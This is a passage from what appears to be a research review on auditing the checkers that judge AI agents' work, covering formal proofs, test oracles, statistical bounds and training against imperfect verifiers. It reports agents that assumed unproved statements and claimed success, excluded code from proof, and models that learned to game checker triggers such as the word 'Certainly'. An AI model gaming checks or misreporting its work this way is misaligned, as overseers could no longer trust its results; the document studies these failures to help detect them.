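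The translation from programs to queries was harder to get right. A certificate shows that z3 answered a query correctly, but Verus may have translated the program into the wrong query. For the last step of Verus's translation, the agents therefore wrote a semantics (a formal definition of what the code being translated means) and a validator that compares each query with it. The validator reported full success in every round of review, yet four of six independent reviews rejected the semantics.

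In the fourth round, a reviewer wrote a symbol name that two of the system's parsers split differently, which led the system to mark a false statement as both validated and certified. The reviewers were separate agents that did not see each other's output but used models from the same family. They exposed errors by building counterexamples, which the system now keeps as test cases it must reject.

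### Passing without a valid proof

Proof languages have commands that skip a proof, which programmers use for unfinished work or for code that the verifier can't handle. Agents can misuse them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an earlier project in which agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a programming language with built-in proof. When an agent couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this. The agent later excluded code from proof in many places. Philipp couldn't ban the command for excluding code, because some code, such as network connections, needs it.

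Other projects have the same problem. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents produced about 5,100 theorems in Lean, another proof language. It also reports that Lean catches most errors but that models still try to "cheat".

The November system has a tool that searches for such commands and compares them with a list of permitted ones. Philipp tested this and the other safeguards by planting attacks. Agents that he had told to deceive the system mostly refused or stopped, so he used a fixed list instead:

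| What the attack changed | Planted | Passed before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate, to "prove" a false claim | 5 | 0 |
| The translation into queries | 39 | 0 |
| A protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| The code, to hide a command that skips a proof | 4 | 2 |
| A test, so that it could never fail | 7 | 7 |
| The code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checker and the validator stopped every attack aimed at them. The failures came from ordinary code that enforced the project's rules. One safeguard stopped agents from changing a specification in an editor but not from the command line. The search tool missed a forbidden command split across two lines.

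The seven useless tests included an empty test, a comparison of a file with itself, and an example whose expected output was blank. All seven passed until Philipp added a check for tests of this kind. The repaired system stopped every attack on the list, but the repairs were written for those attacks. A test that runs properly but never reaches the faulty part of the program would still pass, and only a reviewer could catch it.

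### Correct proofs of the wrong property

An agent could easily prove that every output the faulty sorting checker accepts is in order. The proof would be valid, but the checker would still accept [1,1,1] as output for the input [3,1,2].

The July paper has two real examples. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements about the finished collection of software, but for most modules these statements covered only errors such as overflows and reading outside an array, and didn't establish that the module computed the right result.

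- **Encryption keys:** an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the keys of an SSH connection. Nobody had written the correct order as a property to prove, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange doesn't depend on that order, so it worked too. The error appeared when OpenSSH, an independent program, couldn't exchange the first encrypted packet with it.
- **Message encoding:** FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme with several security levels. An agent's program always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the lowest level. It passed every proof and the official test values for that level, and failed on the values for the higher ones.

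In both cases the evidence that exposed the error came from outside the project.

A specification can also allow deliberate misbehaviour. The theorem for Philipp's SAT certificate checker guarantees only that an accepted certificate is valid. A checker would still satisfy this theorem if it rejected valid certificates on a secret trigger or copied its input to an outsider. Philipp didn't build such a checker, but he concludes that only a review of the specification can rule one out.

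### What the overseer still has to trust

Philipp lists the parts of the system on which a verdict still depends. The main ones are:

| Still trusted | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It defines the wrong property | Human review and attempts to find counterexamples |
| Unproved parsers | The checker judges a different problem | A second parser or mutation tests |
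| Compilers | The program that runs differs from the one in the proof | The two checkers use different compilers |
| Proof tools | They accept a false proof | The two checkers use different proof tools |
| Code that prints the verdict | It misreports the result | A block on changes to the files |

Philipp knows of three bugs that let the version of Verus he used verify a false statement. Certifying z3's answers doesn't catch these bugs, because Verus sends z3 the wrong query and z3 answers it correctly. To guard against them, he also requires a checker built without Verus to accept each certificate.

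The specification is the hardest item to replace with a second tool. An overseer can use wrong outputs and mutants to test whether it is too weak, as for postconditions. Running the formal definitions on small cases also helps. Philipp's agents did this for answer-set programs, which are sets of logical rules, and got the same answers as an existing solver on all 958 programs they tried. But Philipp found other programs on which the solver was wrong.

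Asking a model whether the specification means the right thing is less reliable. *ProofPatch* (2026) reports that a language model judging whether formal mathematical statements matched their informal versions was right on 84.5% of them and caught 87% of the mismatches. On 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 as mismatches, but only 40 of them were. An overseer who relied on such a judge would have to check many false alarms on difficult material and would still miss some errors.

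Both of Philipp's papers are single-author reports on his own systems. Other people can rerun the proofs and checkers, but the accounts of what the agents did are harder to confirm, and he says they show what happened, not how often it happens. He also tentatively estimates that agents reduced the human work of verification by a factor of 20 to 40, based on a single comparison in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of a junior developer's work. If agents save that much work elsewhere, an overseer could reasonably ask for a proof whenever someone can formally define a correct output. For tasks such as judging whether an agent handled a customer's refund well, writing that definition may be harder than writing the checker.

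## Deciding that a test output is wrong when the overseer cannot solve the task

Without a proof that the checker is correct, an overseer has to test it on outputs, and needs to know which of those outputs are wrong without relying on the checker. People can often do this even when they can't do the task. Someone who couldn't draw up a school timetable can still see that one is wrong if it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. The overseer needs to know only one rule to label that timetable wrong. Labels for other outputs may depend on a reference solution or a model's opinion, and the audit can't be more reliable than its labels.

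### What a label rests on

Mughal and Bilal sort 83 studies of model-based test oracles by the source of a verdict's authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend it. Two tests can look identical but differ in their source, because one encodes a sentence from the documentation and the other a model's guess. The largest group, 35 studies, relies on a written description of what the program should do. Another 17 rely on the program's existing code or tests, and 17 rely only on what the model learned in training. The other 14 rely on criteria that a person supplies (7), a separate implementation (5) or an earlier version of the program (2). Crashes and malformed outputs are a seventh source, but no study uses them as its main one.

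Mughal and Bilal distinguish the source of a verdict's authority from how the verdict is computed. "A model judged it" describes only the computation, since the model may have applied a specification, a person's criteria or its own knowledge. They argue that the source of authority limits how far anyone should trust the verdict, but they present this as a conceptual claim and did not measure it. A faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

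An overseer can obtain wrong outputs in five main ways, which fit into this scheme as follows:

| How the overseer gets a wrong output | What the label rests on | What the overseer must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Break a requirement that the task states | The written description | What the requirement means |
| Damage a trusted reference solution | A separate implementation | That the reference is correct and the damage matters |
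| Solve small cases by brute force | A separate implementation | How to recognise a correct answer |
| Find outputs that can't all be right | The description, or a model's knowledge if a model proposed the relation | That the relation holds for all correct outputs |
| Use an easier task | Whatever established the known answer | The answer, and that the easier task is similar enough |

The method that takes the least knowledge is to make an output break a requirement stated in the task. The overseer can then justify labeling it wrong by pointing to the sentence that states the requirement. But an audit also requires correct outputs, and this method can't supply them. For example, a timetable that never puts a teacher in two rooms at once may still be wrong for some other reason.

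A trusted reference answer can supply both correct and incorrect test outputs. As with near-misses, the overseer has to confirm that a change makes the output wrong, but for simple answers this can be certain in advance. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) alters known answers in ways that are certain either to preserve their meaning or to change it. If the answer is 0.5, for example, rejecting 1/2 is a false rejection and accepting 0.6 is a false acceptance. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers this way, without anyone judging the candidates one by one. The method requires a clear rule about what counts as the same answer. If the task asks for a decimal, rejecting 1/2 may be right, so the audit separates faults in a checker from ambiguities in what it should accept.

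A brute-force program can replace the reference on small cases. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from a programming contest, where the task is to decide whether two rows of up to 200,000 cards can be made to match by rearranging each row and turning wildcards into any of seven letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't solve the problem directly, but it could write a slow program whose answers for rows of up to ten cards all matched the contest site's. Such programs are easy to get right, as in the AtCoder audit, but they can't supply labels for faults that appear only on large inputs, such as a total too big for the program being tested to store.

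If several solutions are available, their agreement can also serve as a weaker label. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) discards a test when accepted programs disagree about its answer, but doesn't label the answer wrong, because accepted programs may share defects.

### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any of them. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace the method to a 1998 technical report, Chen, Cheung and Yiu's *Metamorphic Testing*. It has five steps:

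1. State a relation that correct outputs must satisfy.
2. Choose some inputs.
3. Change each input as the relation prescribes.
4. Run the program on the original and changed inputs.
5. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points. If every road runs both ways, swapping the start and destination can't change the length of the shortest route.

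Suppose town A has a 1 km road to B and a 2 km road to C. From B to D is 10 km, and from C to D is 2 km. A faulty shortest-route program always takes the shortest road to a town it hasn't visited. From A to D it goes through B and reports 11 km, but from D to A it goes through C and reports 4 km. The shortest route should have the same length in both directions, so at least one answer is wrong.

To audit a checker, the overseer submits both conflicting answers as candidates. If the checker accepts both, the overseer knows it has accepted at least one wrong answer, even without knowing the shortest route. Satisfying the relation doesn't show that an answer is right, because a program that doubled every distance would report 8 km in both directions and still satisfy it.

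Liu and colleagues tested how well people could find such relations. Students with no experience of the method had three hours of training and then 90 minutes for each program. They worked on five Java programs and found 99 valid relations in total. The researchers then planted faults in the programs and measured how much of the benefit of a full oracle the relations provided:

share of benefit = (R − C) / (O − C)

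Here R is the number of faults found with the relations, O the number found by random testing with a full oracle, and C the number found by random testing that detects only crashes. On average, three to six relations were enough to reach 90%, depending on the program. In 30 of 51 cases, one student's relations for a program were enough. The relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs that the researchers hadn't known about.

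These results are encouraging for a weak overseer, but the researchers had chosen programs that the students knew enough to understand. Trainers who knew the specifications well also removed the invalid relations, usually in less than a minute each. An overseer without that knowledge could ask a model for relations, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can propose relations that sound plausible but are false. The overseer's main difficulty would then be validating relations rather than finding them.

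A relation that holds only most of the time produces false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied the method to language models, and people examined 967 violations. On average, only 62% were real errors. Some tasks have several correct answers. David Bowie both sang and wrote "Space Oddity", for example, so a model that changes its answer from "singer" to "author" hasn't made a mistake. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), the method is more reliable for optimisation problems because many mathematical relations provably hold. For instance, adding a constraint to a minimisation problem can never lower the minimum.

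### Easier tasks with known answers

An overseer can also test a checker on tasks that someone has already solved. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) has a model write a checker for each mathematical statement, to decide whether a proposed counterexample refutes it. The researchers also collected 347 statements known to be true. These have no counterexamples, so any proposed counterexample must be wrong, even if nobody can follow its mathematics.

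A researcher on the team with graduate training in the relevant areas judged 177 proposed counterexamples for the main audit and traced no error to a faulty checker. The team had earlier tried writing tests for the checkers' code by hand, but gave up because judging the code was slow and subjective. Labelling outputs was easier, but still required someone who understood the subject.

Testing a checker on easier tasks is most useful when the same checker will handle the hard ones. If a model writes a new checker for each task, the overseer learns how well the model writes checkers for tasks with known answers, but not whether its next checker will be good. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Veritas*, where they graded model-written checkers against certified verdicts. Otterson found that test suites written by the same model vary widely, which is a reason to test each checker.

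### Errors nobody thought of

A serious objection to all of these methods is that planted errors reveal only the failures somebody thought of. If neither the checker's author nor the overseer has seen the company policy on confirming refunds with the customer, for example, the overseer won't plant a run that skips the confirmation. If such a run turns up anyway, the overseer will label it correct and count the checker's acceptance as a success. A checker that rightly rejected it would appear too strict.

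Mechanical changes answer part of the objection, because no one has to foresee each fault. A mutation tool alters every comparison in a program, including ones whose purpose nobody remembers. But it can only change what the reference already does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic rewards for training language models, distinguishes errors by the judge from errors in the specification, which a better judge would not fix.

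A stronger reply is that a more capable model can propose errors the overseer would not have thought of, and the overseer can confirm them by running code. This helps because recognising a requirement when someone points it out is much easier than remembering it unaided. For example, an overseer who has forgotten about repeated numbers might not think to submit [1,1,1] to the faulty sorting checker. Once a model suggests it, the overseer can run the checker, see that it accepts the list, and count the numbers to confirm that the list is wrong.

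This reply is weaker if the same model wrote the checker, because the model may have the same blind spots or leave out errors it knows about, as with mutants written by a test suite's own author. Sion and April provide some evidence on blind spots. Their experiment on three small web services also included tests from a verifier, a model that had seen neither the conversation nor the tests of the model that built the services (the builder). The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs:

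| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| A model from another company | 85.1% |

Using the same model again in a fresh context helped. Using another company's model did not help, but the experiment compared only one pair of models, and the second may have been worse at the job. The experiment also used faults that break requirements in the specification, so it doesn't show whether either model would discover a requirement that the specification omits.

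The verifiers' questions come closer to testing this. Sion and April deliberately left five points in one specification open. When the same model worked from the specification before seeing the code, it often asked about two of them, including whether a payment key may be empty. The builder never raised either point, nor did the other company's model or a verifier that started from the code. None of them asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, the paper's own example of a question a specification can leave open.

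The reply fails completely when running the software can't settle whether an output is wrong. For example, running an agent that issues a refund can show that it didn't ask for confirmation, but not that it should have. Sion and April therefore propose a Verification Contract, a list of what must be demonstrated before anyone accepts the software. A model may draft the contract, but a person approves it before the software exists, and any unresolved ambiguities are recorded as open questions. The experiment didn't use such contracts, so their benefit is untested.

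### A test with four kinds of defect

Even when a second model reviews the evidence, someone still needs to know what can go wrong. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied AI agents that change computer network settings. After a change, their system collects a dossier of observations from the routers. Fixed rules and a model must both approve the dossier before the system marks the job complete.

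The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, which gave 24. Each altered dossier had one of these defects:

- It contained an outdated snapshot of the network.
- It attributed an output to a command that wasn't on the approved list.
- A later observation contradicted an earlier one.
- It presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a router.

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every dossier three times without knowing which ones had been altered. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. An overseer who treated consistency or agreement between models as a sign of reliability would have been misled. A small rule-based checker that the researchers wrote for these four defects before the test accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

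The perfect score shows that precise rules can catch defects that someone has already described. It doesn't show whether the rules would catch a fifth kind of defect, because the 24 dossiers contain only four kinds, repeated in six settings, and the researchers knew all four when they wrote the rules. The system's original rules caught only the defects they were designed to catch. They rejected all 27 dossiers with stale, substituted or wrong-router evidence in an earlier experiment, but accepted all 24 of the newly altered dossiers.

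The models' result is also limited because both models are small or fast and come from one company. A stronger one might have noticed some of the defects. The test also used defects that an exact rule can catch. Zhang, Huang and Qiu say a fair test of a model's judgment would need unfamiliar observations that require interpretation, with labels from an independent source.

### Requirements that the task doesn't contain

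A model that searches widely for errors can also invent requirements. *When Verification Explores Too Far* describes a pilot in which a model read a software requirement and wrote tests without seeing the program. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions pushed it to go beyond the public examples. They called a test valid if the requirement supported it, and counted how many different kinds of useful behaviour the valid tests covered. In one case, the results were:

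| Instructions | Valid tests | Kinds of useful behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 100% | 1 |
| Baseline | 75% | 2 |
| Strongest push to explore | 30% | 9 |

Five of the nine kinds appeared only under the exploratory instructions, but 70% of the exploratory tests were invalid. An overseer who counted every new test as an improvement would have made the checker reject correct work. The pilot covered only two families of bugs. A second round of labelling agreed with the original labels on 81% of a sample, so some of the validity labels are uncertain. The researchers also judged validity with the help of a program known to be correct, which an overseer may not have.

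Invented requirements were much rarer in Sion and April's experiment, where the specifications were more precise. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, mostly because they demanded something that the specification left open. But a rule that blocks a program if any test fails still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs when the tests came from the same model in a fresh context. That count was taken after the researchers had corrected a fault in their own test software. Sion and April say that deriving tests from a specification without inventing requirements is an unsolved problem.

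The overseer can reduce mistakes by asking the model to cite the sentence in the task description that each proposed error violates. If the sentence supports the claim, the overseer can include the error in the audit. If no sentence does, the model may have invented the requirement or found one that everyone else overlooked. Running the candidate won't show which, so the overseer has to ask whoever set the task.

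## How much a clean audit proves

Suppose a checker rejects all 300 wrong outputs in an audit. It may reject every wrong output, or the audit may have missed the ones it accepts. Statistics can put an upper limit on how common those are, but the limit depends on how the auditor chose the 300 outputs. Its practical meaning depends on who will submit work to the checker and how often they can try.

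### The bound from n rejections

Let f be the checker's false-acceptance rate. If the auditor drew n wrong outputs independently and at random from those the checker will meet in use, the probability that it rejects them all is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 0.1%, a run of 300 rejections happens 74% of the time. With f at 5%, it almost never happens. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

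upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30 rejections support a rate below about 10%, and 300 support a rate below 1%. The auditor would need three million rejections to support a rate below one in a million.

If the checker accepts one of the 300 outputs, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the auditor then repairs the checker and it rejects all 300, the auditor still needs a new sample to establish the 1% bound, because the repair was aimed at one of those outputs.

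Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, gives an example of how little a small sample can rule out. Before training a model on programming tasks, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from it and counted how many of those that passed the task's few original tests failed a much larger set. On one task, only four programs passed the original tests, and none of them failed the larger set. Zhang calculates that this result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 60% among programs that pass the original tests. (This is higher than the 53% given by the formula above because Zhang used a slightly stricter interval.) During training, more than half of the programs that passed the original tests on that task failed the larger set.

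The bound also applies only to outputs drawn the same way as the sample. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 of Abrich's runs with missing or wrong work, which by the formula would put f below 1.8%, but they accepted the six runs described earlier that had an unwanted duplicate. Changing which model produces the outputs can matter as much as changing the kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that judged answers without a reference solution and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

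### Why 300 mutants can count for far fewer

Mutants of the same program aren't independent samples. A test suite that never tries an empty list will miss every mutant that goes wrong only on empty lists, and one added test may catch them all. Verdicts on such mutants tend to agree, so the auditor learns less from the tenth than from the first.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it by replacing n with an effective sample size:

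effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of mutants per program, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two mutants of the same program. Every mutant counts in full if ρ is 0, while all the mutants of a program count as one if ρ is 1.

*Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, though some of this may come from some questions being harder than others. At that correlation, eight answers give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. An audit of 300 outputs in groups of eight would have an effective sample size of about 64, and the upper bound on the checker's error rate would rise from 1% to 4.7%.

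Adding mutants of the same programs helps very little. With ρ at 0.53, even an unlimited number of mutants of one program is worth fewer than two independent outputs, so the auditor learns more by adding programs. Using more than one mutation scheme also helps, since a suite's result can change with the scheme.

An auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean audit, because all the verdicts are the same. The auditor has to use a value from an audit that found errors, or count each program once. Abrich's 168 runs come from 16 task templates, and 16 independent rejections support only the claim that the rate is below 17%.

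Zhang had enough errors to measure the effect of clustering. Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests in training but failed the larger set, 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger tests. If the programs had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 2 percentage points. Because they cluster by task, the interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give.

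### From the error rate to the accepted outputs

As noted earlier, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how common wrong submissions are. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. A checker that has rejected 30 out of 30 independent wrong outputs could still be this bad. If w is the share of submissions that are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = 0.10w / (0.10w + 0.95(1 − w))

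If 30% of submissions are wrong, the numerator is 0.03 and the denominator 0.695, so about 4% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If 90% are wrong, the figures are 0.09 and 0.185, and about 49% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The next table adds a checker with a false-acceptance rate of 1%, the limit that 300 independent rejections support:

| Wrong submissions | Wrong among accepted, f = 10% | Wrong among accepted, f = 1% |
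|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 48.6% | 8.7% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 51.0% |

When a team moves a well-tested checker to harder tasks or to a weaker model's work, many of the outputs it accepts can therefore be wrong, even if neither of the checker's error rates has changed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared models on HumanEval and MBPP and found that the less often a model was right on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed a fuller set of tests.

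### Repeated tries

Many systems let a model try until the checker accepts. If each wrong attempt has an independent probability f of passing, the probability that at least one of k wrong attempts passes is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a checker accepts 1% of wrong outputs, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 10% over ten independent wrong attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. An audit that supports a 1% false-acceptance rate is therefore no reassurance when a model has 300 tries.

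When a model can retry until the checker accepts an output, the checker accepts wrong outputs mostly on the hardest tasks. For example, a checker might accept every correct output and 1% of wrong ones, and the model might have 100 tasks. On 50 of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and on the other 50 the model can never succeed. With one attempt per task, the checker accepts about 25 correct outputs and fewer than one wrong one, so 3% of the accepted outputs are wrong. With up to 100 attempts per task, it accepts an output on all 50 of the easier tasks, nearly always a correct one. But it also accepts a wrong output on about 32 of the impossible tasks, so 39% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

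Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off on HumanEval, using up to 200 programs per problem. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed. Even when they didn't count computation against the score, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because the risk of a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a correct one. They tested models from 2024. Stronger models may gain from more attempts, but more attempts still can't make an accepted program more likely to be right.

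A model's attempts at the same task are seldom independent. If it makes the same mistake 100 times, the checker has in effect judged only one output, so 63% overstates the risk. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates how to divide a budget between attempts and checks, and accounts for this dependence by modelling the correlation between different generators and between repeated calls to the same checker.

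### Deliberate search

Optimising against the checker is worse than trying repeatedly because it changes which wrong outputs the checker receives. A checker might work perfectly except that it accepts any file containing one particular 20-character string. Random wrong outputs would almost never contain the string, so the checker would pass an audit of a million of them, but anyone who read its code could get any wrong output accepted by adding the string.

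The sampling bound can be stretched to cover a new source of outputs, but only a little. Let f_P be the false-acceptance rate on the wrong outputs that the auditor sampled, and f_Q the rate on those from the new source. If no wrong output is more than M times as common in the new source as in the old one, then

f_Q ≤ M · f_P

If f_P is 1%, the limit reaches 100% when M is 100. A model that optimises against the checker can easily make an output 100 times more common, and the audit then guarantees nothing.

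If a searcher fails on n randomly chosen tasks, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on its success rate on similar tasks. A stronger searcher may find more, and another method can give a very different answer even for the same checkers. Rajan's 61 failed searches on Terminal-Bench-Science would put the upper bound just under 5%, yet fixed damage to the reference outputs got past five of 40 checkers.

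### Estimating the defects nobody found

The bounds so far concern the share of wrong outputs that pass. An overseer may also want to know how many separate defects remain in the checker. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed estimating this by planting errors, a method called error seeding. The share of planted errors that a tester finds shows roughly what share of the real ones they find:

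estimated real defects = real defects found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

For example, an auditor weakens a copy of a checker in 20 places. A colleague who doesn't know where the changes are finds 15 of them, along with six real defects. The estimated total is 6 × 20/15 = 8 real defects, which would leave two still to be found.

This assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because nobody can plant a defect they haven't thought of. If the six real defects the colleague found are only a quarter of the total, there were 24 and 18 remain.

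A second method uses two auditors who work separately. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next, and so call it capture–recapture. If auditor A finds a defects, auditor B finds b, and c of them are the same, then

estimated total = a × b / c

Say A finds 20 defects, B finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. B has found half of the defects A found, which suggests that B finds half of all defects, so there should be 30 in total. Together they have found 25, which leaves five unfound.

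When five coding agents audited AtCoder's tests, Codex's tests exposed 589 wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted. The other four agents' tests together exposed 776, including 459 that Codex's tests also exposed. The estimated total is 589 × 776/459, or about 996 wrong programs. The agents found 906 in all, so by this estimate they missed about 90.

That figure is probably too low, because a misreading that all five agents shared would hide the same wrong programs from each of them. In the smaller example, suppose the checker has another 20 defects that neither auditor can see. The true total is now 50, but neither auditor's count has changed, so the estimate is still 30. Some defects are also easier to find than others, which lowers the estimate too, because both auditors find the obvious ones and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

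The estimate can also be too high if the two auditors look in different places, because their findings will overlap little. If there is no overlap, the formula can't be used. An overseer who knows that the auditors think alike should treat the result as a minimum.

### Very high reliability

Sampling is impractical when even rare failures are unacceptable. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), with aircraft control software as a leading example. Regulators had asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test for that long before the aircraft enters service.

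Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an observer starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To be confident of a much longer period, the observer must have had strong evidence before the test. They considered good development practice, backup versions and proof, among other sources of such evidence, and concluded that none could justify a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

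The same calculation works for a checker. If every false-acceptance rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after n rejections the probability that the checker will also reject the next k wrong outputs is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

If a checker has rejected all 300 wrong outputs in an audit, the chance that it rejects all of the next 300 is about 50%, and the chance that it rejects all of the next 30,000 is about 1%. A checker that screens a few deliveries a week may never see 30,000 wrong outputs. One that scores a model's work during training may see that many within hours, and a false acceptance there changes how the model behaves.

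### Training when the errors are random

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers each task several times and the checker scores the answers. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If a wrong answer passes, training reinforces it like a correct one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this with a simplified model of learning called a bandit, in which the learner chooses repeatedly among options and shifts towards those that pay. They assume that the checker errs at random, so that its mistakes depend on whether an answer is right but on nothing else about it. The outcome then depends on

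J = true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate

If p is the share of wrong answers, its rate of change is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the scores. Everything except J is positive. If J is above zero, the wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing is learned, and if it is below zero, the wrong answers take over. Noise above that threshold should slow learning without changing where it ends.

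The condition concerns rates, so training can succeed even when most accepted answers are wrong. The checker that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85, but if 95% of the answers are wrong, two thirds of those it accepts will be wrong. Each correct answer is still far more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one, so correct answers become more common. This requires the model to produce some correct answers to begin with, because training can't reinforce answers that never appear.

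Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks and flipped some verdicts at random. As predicted, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. But noise lowered the score the model had reached by the end of its training. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final score of 20.8 with clean verdicts. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

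Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for checker errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and, for a random share of groups, reversed the test results of every answer in the group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

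Reversing whole groups is a mild kind of error. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so if 20% are reversed, the average push still points the right way, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal strength. At a noise rate of 10%, errors applied to individual answers appeared to do more harm than errors applied to whole groups, though few of those runs were repeated. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments don't represent lasting blind spots.

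*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Training a maths model on incorrect answer keys left it 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate than training it on clean ones, and no better than rewarding it only for putting its answer in the right format. A wrong key rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong answer every time, so the errors never average out.

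### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of lasting checker errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact checker is easy to write, and added one flaw at a time to the checker. With the exact checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

Random errors delayed learning, and so did consistent false rejections. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. Consistent false acceptances were more harmful:

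- **Close answers:** a checker that accepted answers near the right one was soon accepting almost everything. Improvement then stopped, because an approximate answer earned as much as an exact one.
- **The word "Certainly":** a checker that accepted any answer containing this word also halted progress early. The model began its answers with it and mostly went on to do the sum properly.
- **The word "python":** here accuracy collapsed. The model began writing program code that it couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* gives a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

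To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average before training. They call this the phrase's conditional advantage. Rewarding a common phrase leads to a plateau if the phrase goes with good answers and to collapse if it goes with bad ones. A rare phrase that goes with bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

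A low false-acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that a checker will work well in training. In one comparison, the researchers changed the checker that accepted close answers to accept only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so it would have scored better on any fair sample taken before training. But training against it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

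When one step in ten used the exact checker, progress was delayed instead of levelling off. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

These flaws were artificial, but models have found similar ones without help. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which a language model scored the answers and could be fooled by phrases that sound like the start of an argument. By the end of the run, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

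### A preregistered test with a real test suite

Zhang studied what happens with the errors that a test suite already has, and fixed the main measurements and the standard for success before there were any results. Zhang trained two groups of models that differed only in the tests that supplied the reward. One group used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Each group consisted of five 400-step training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhang then used the larger kind of test suite to score both groups on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

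The models trained on the larger suites scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, so someone watching only that score would have overestimated progress.

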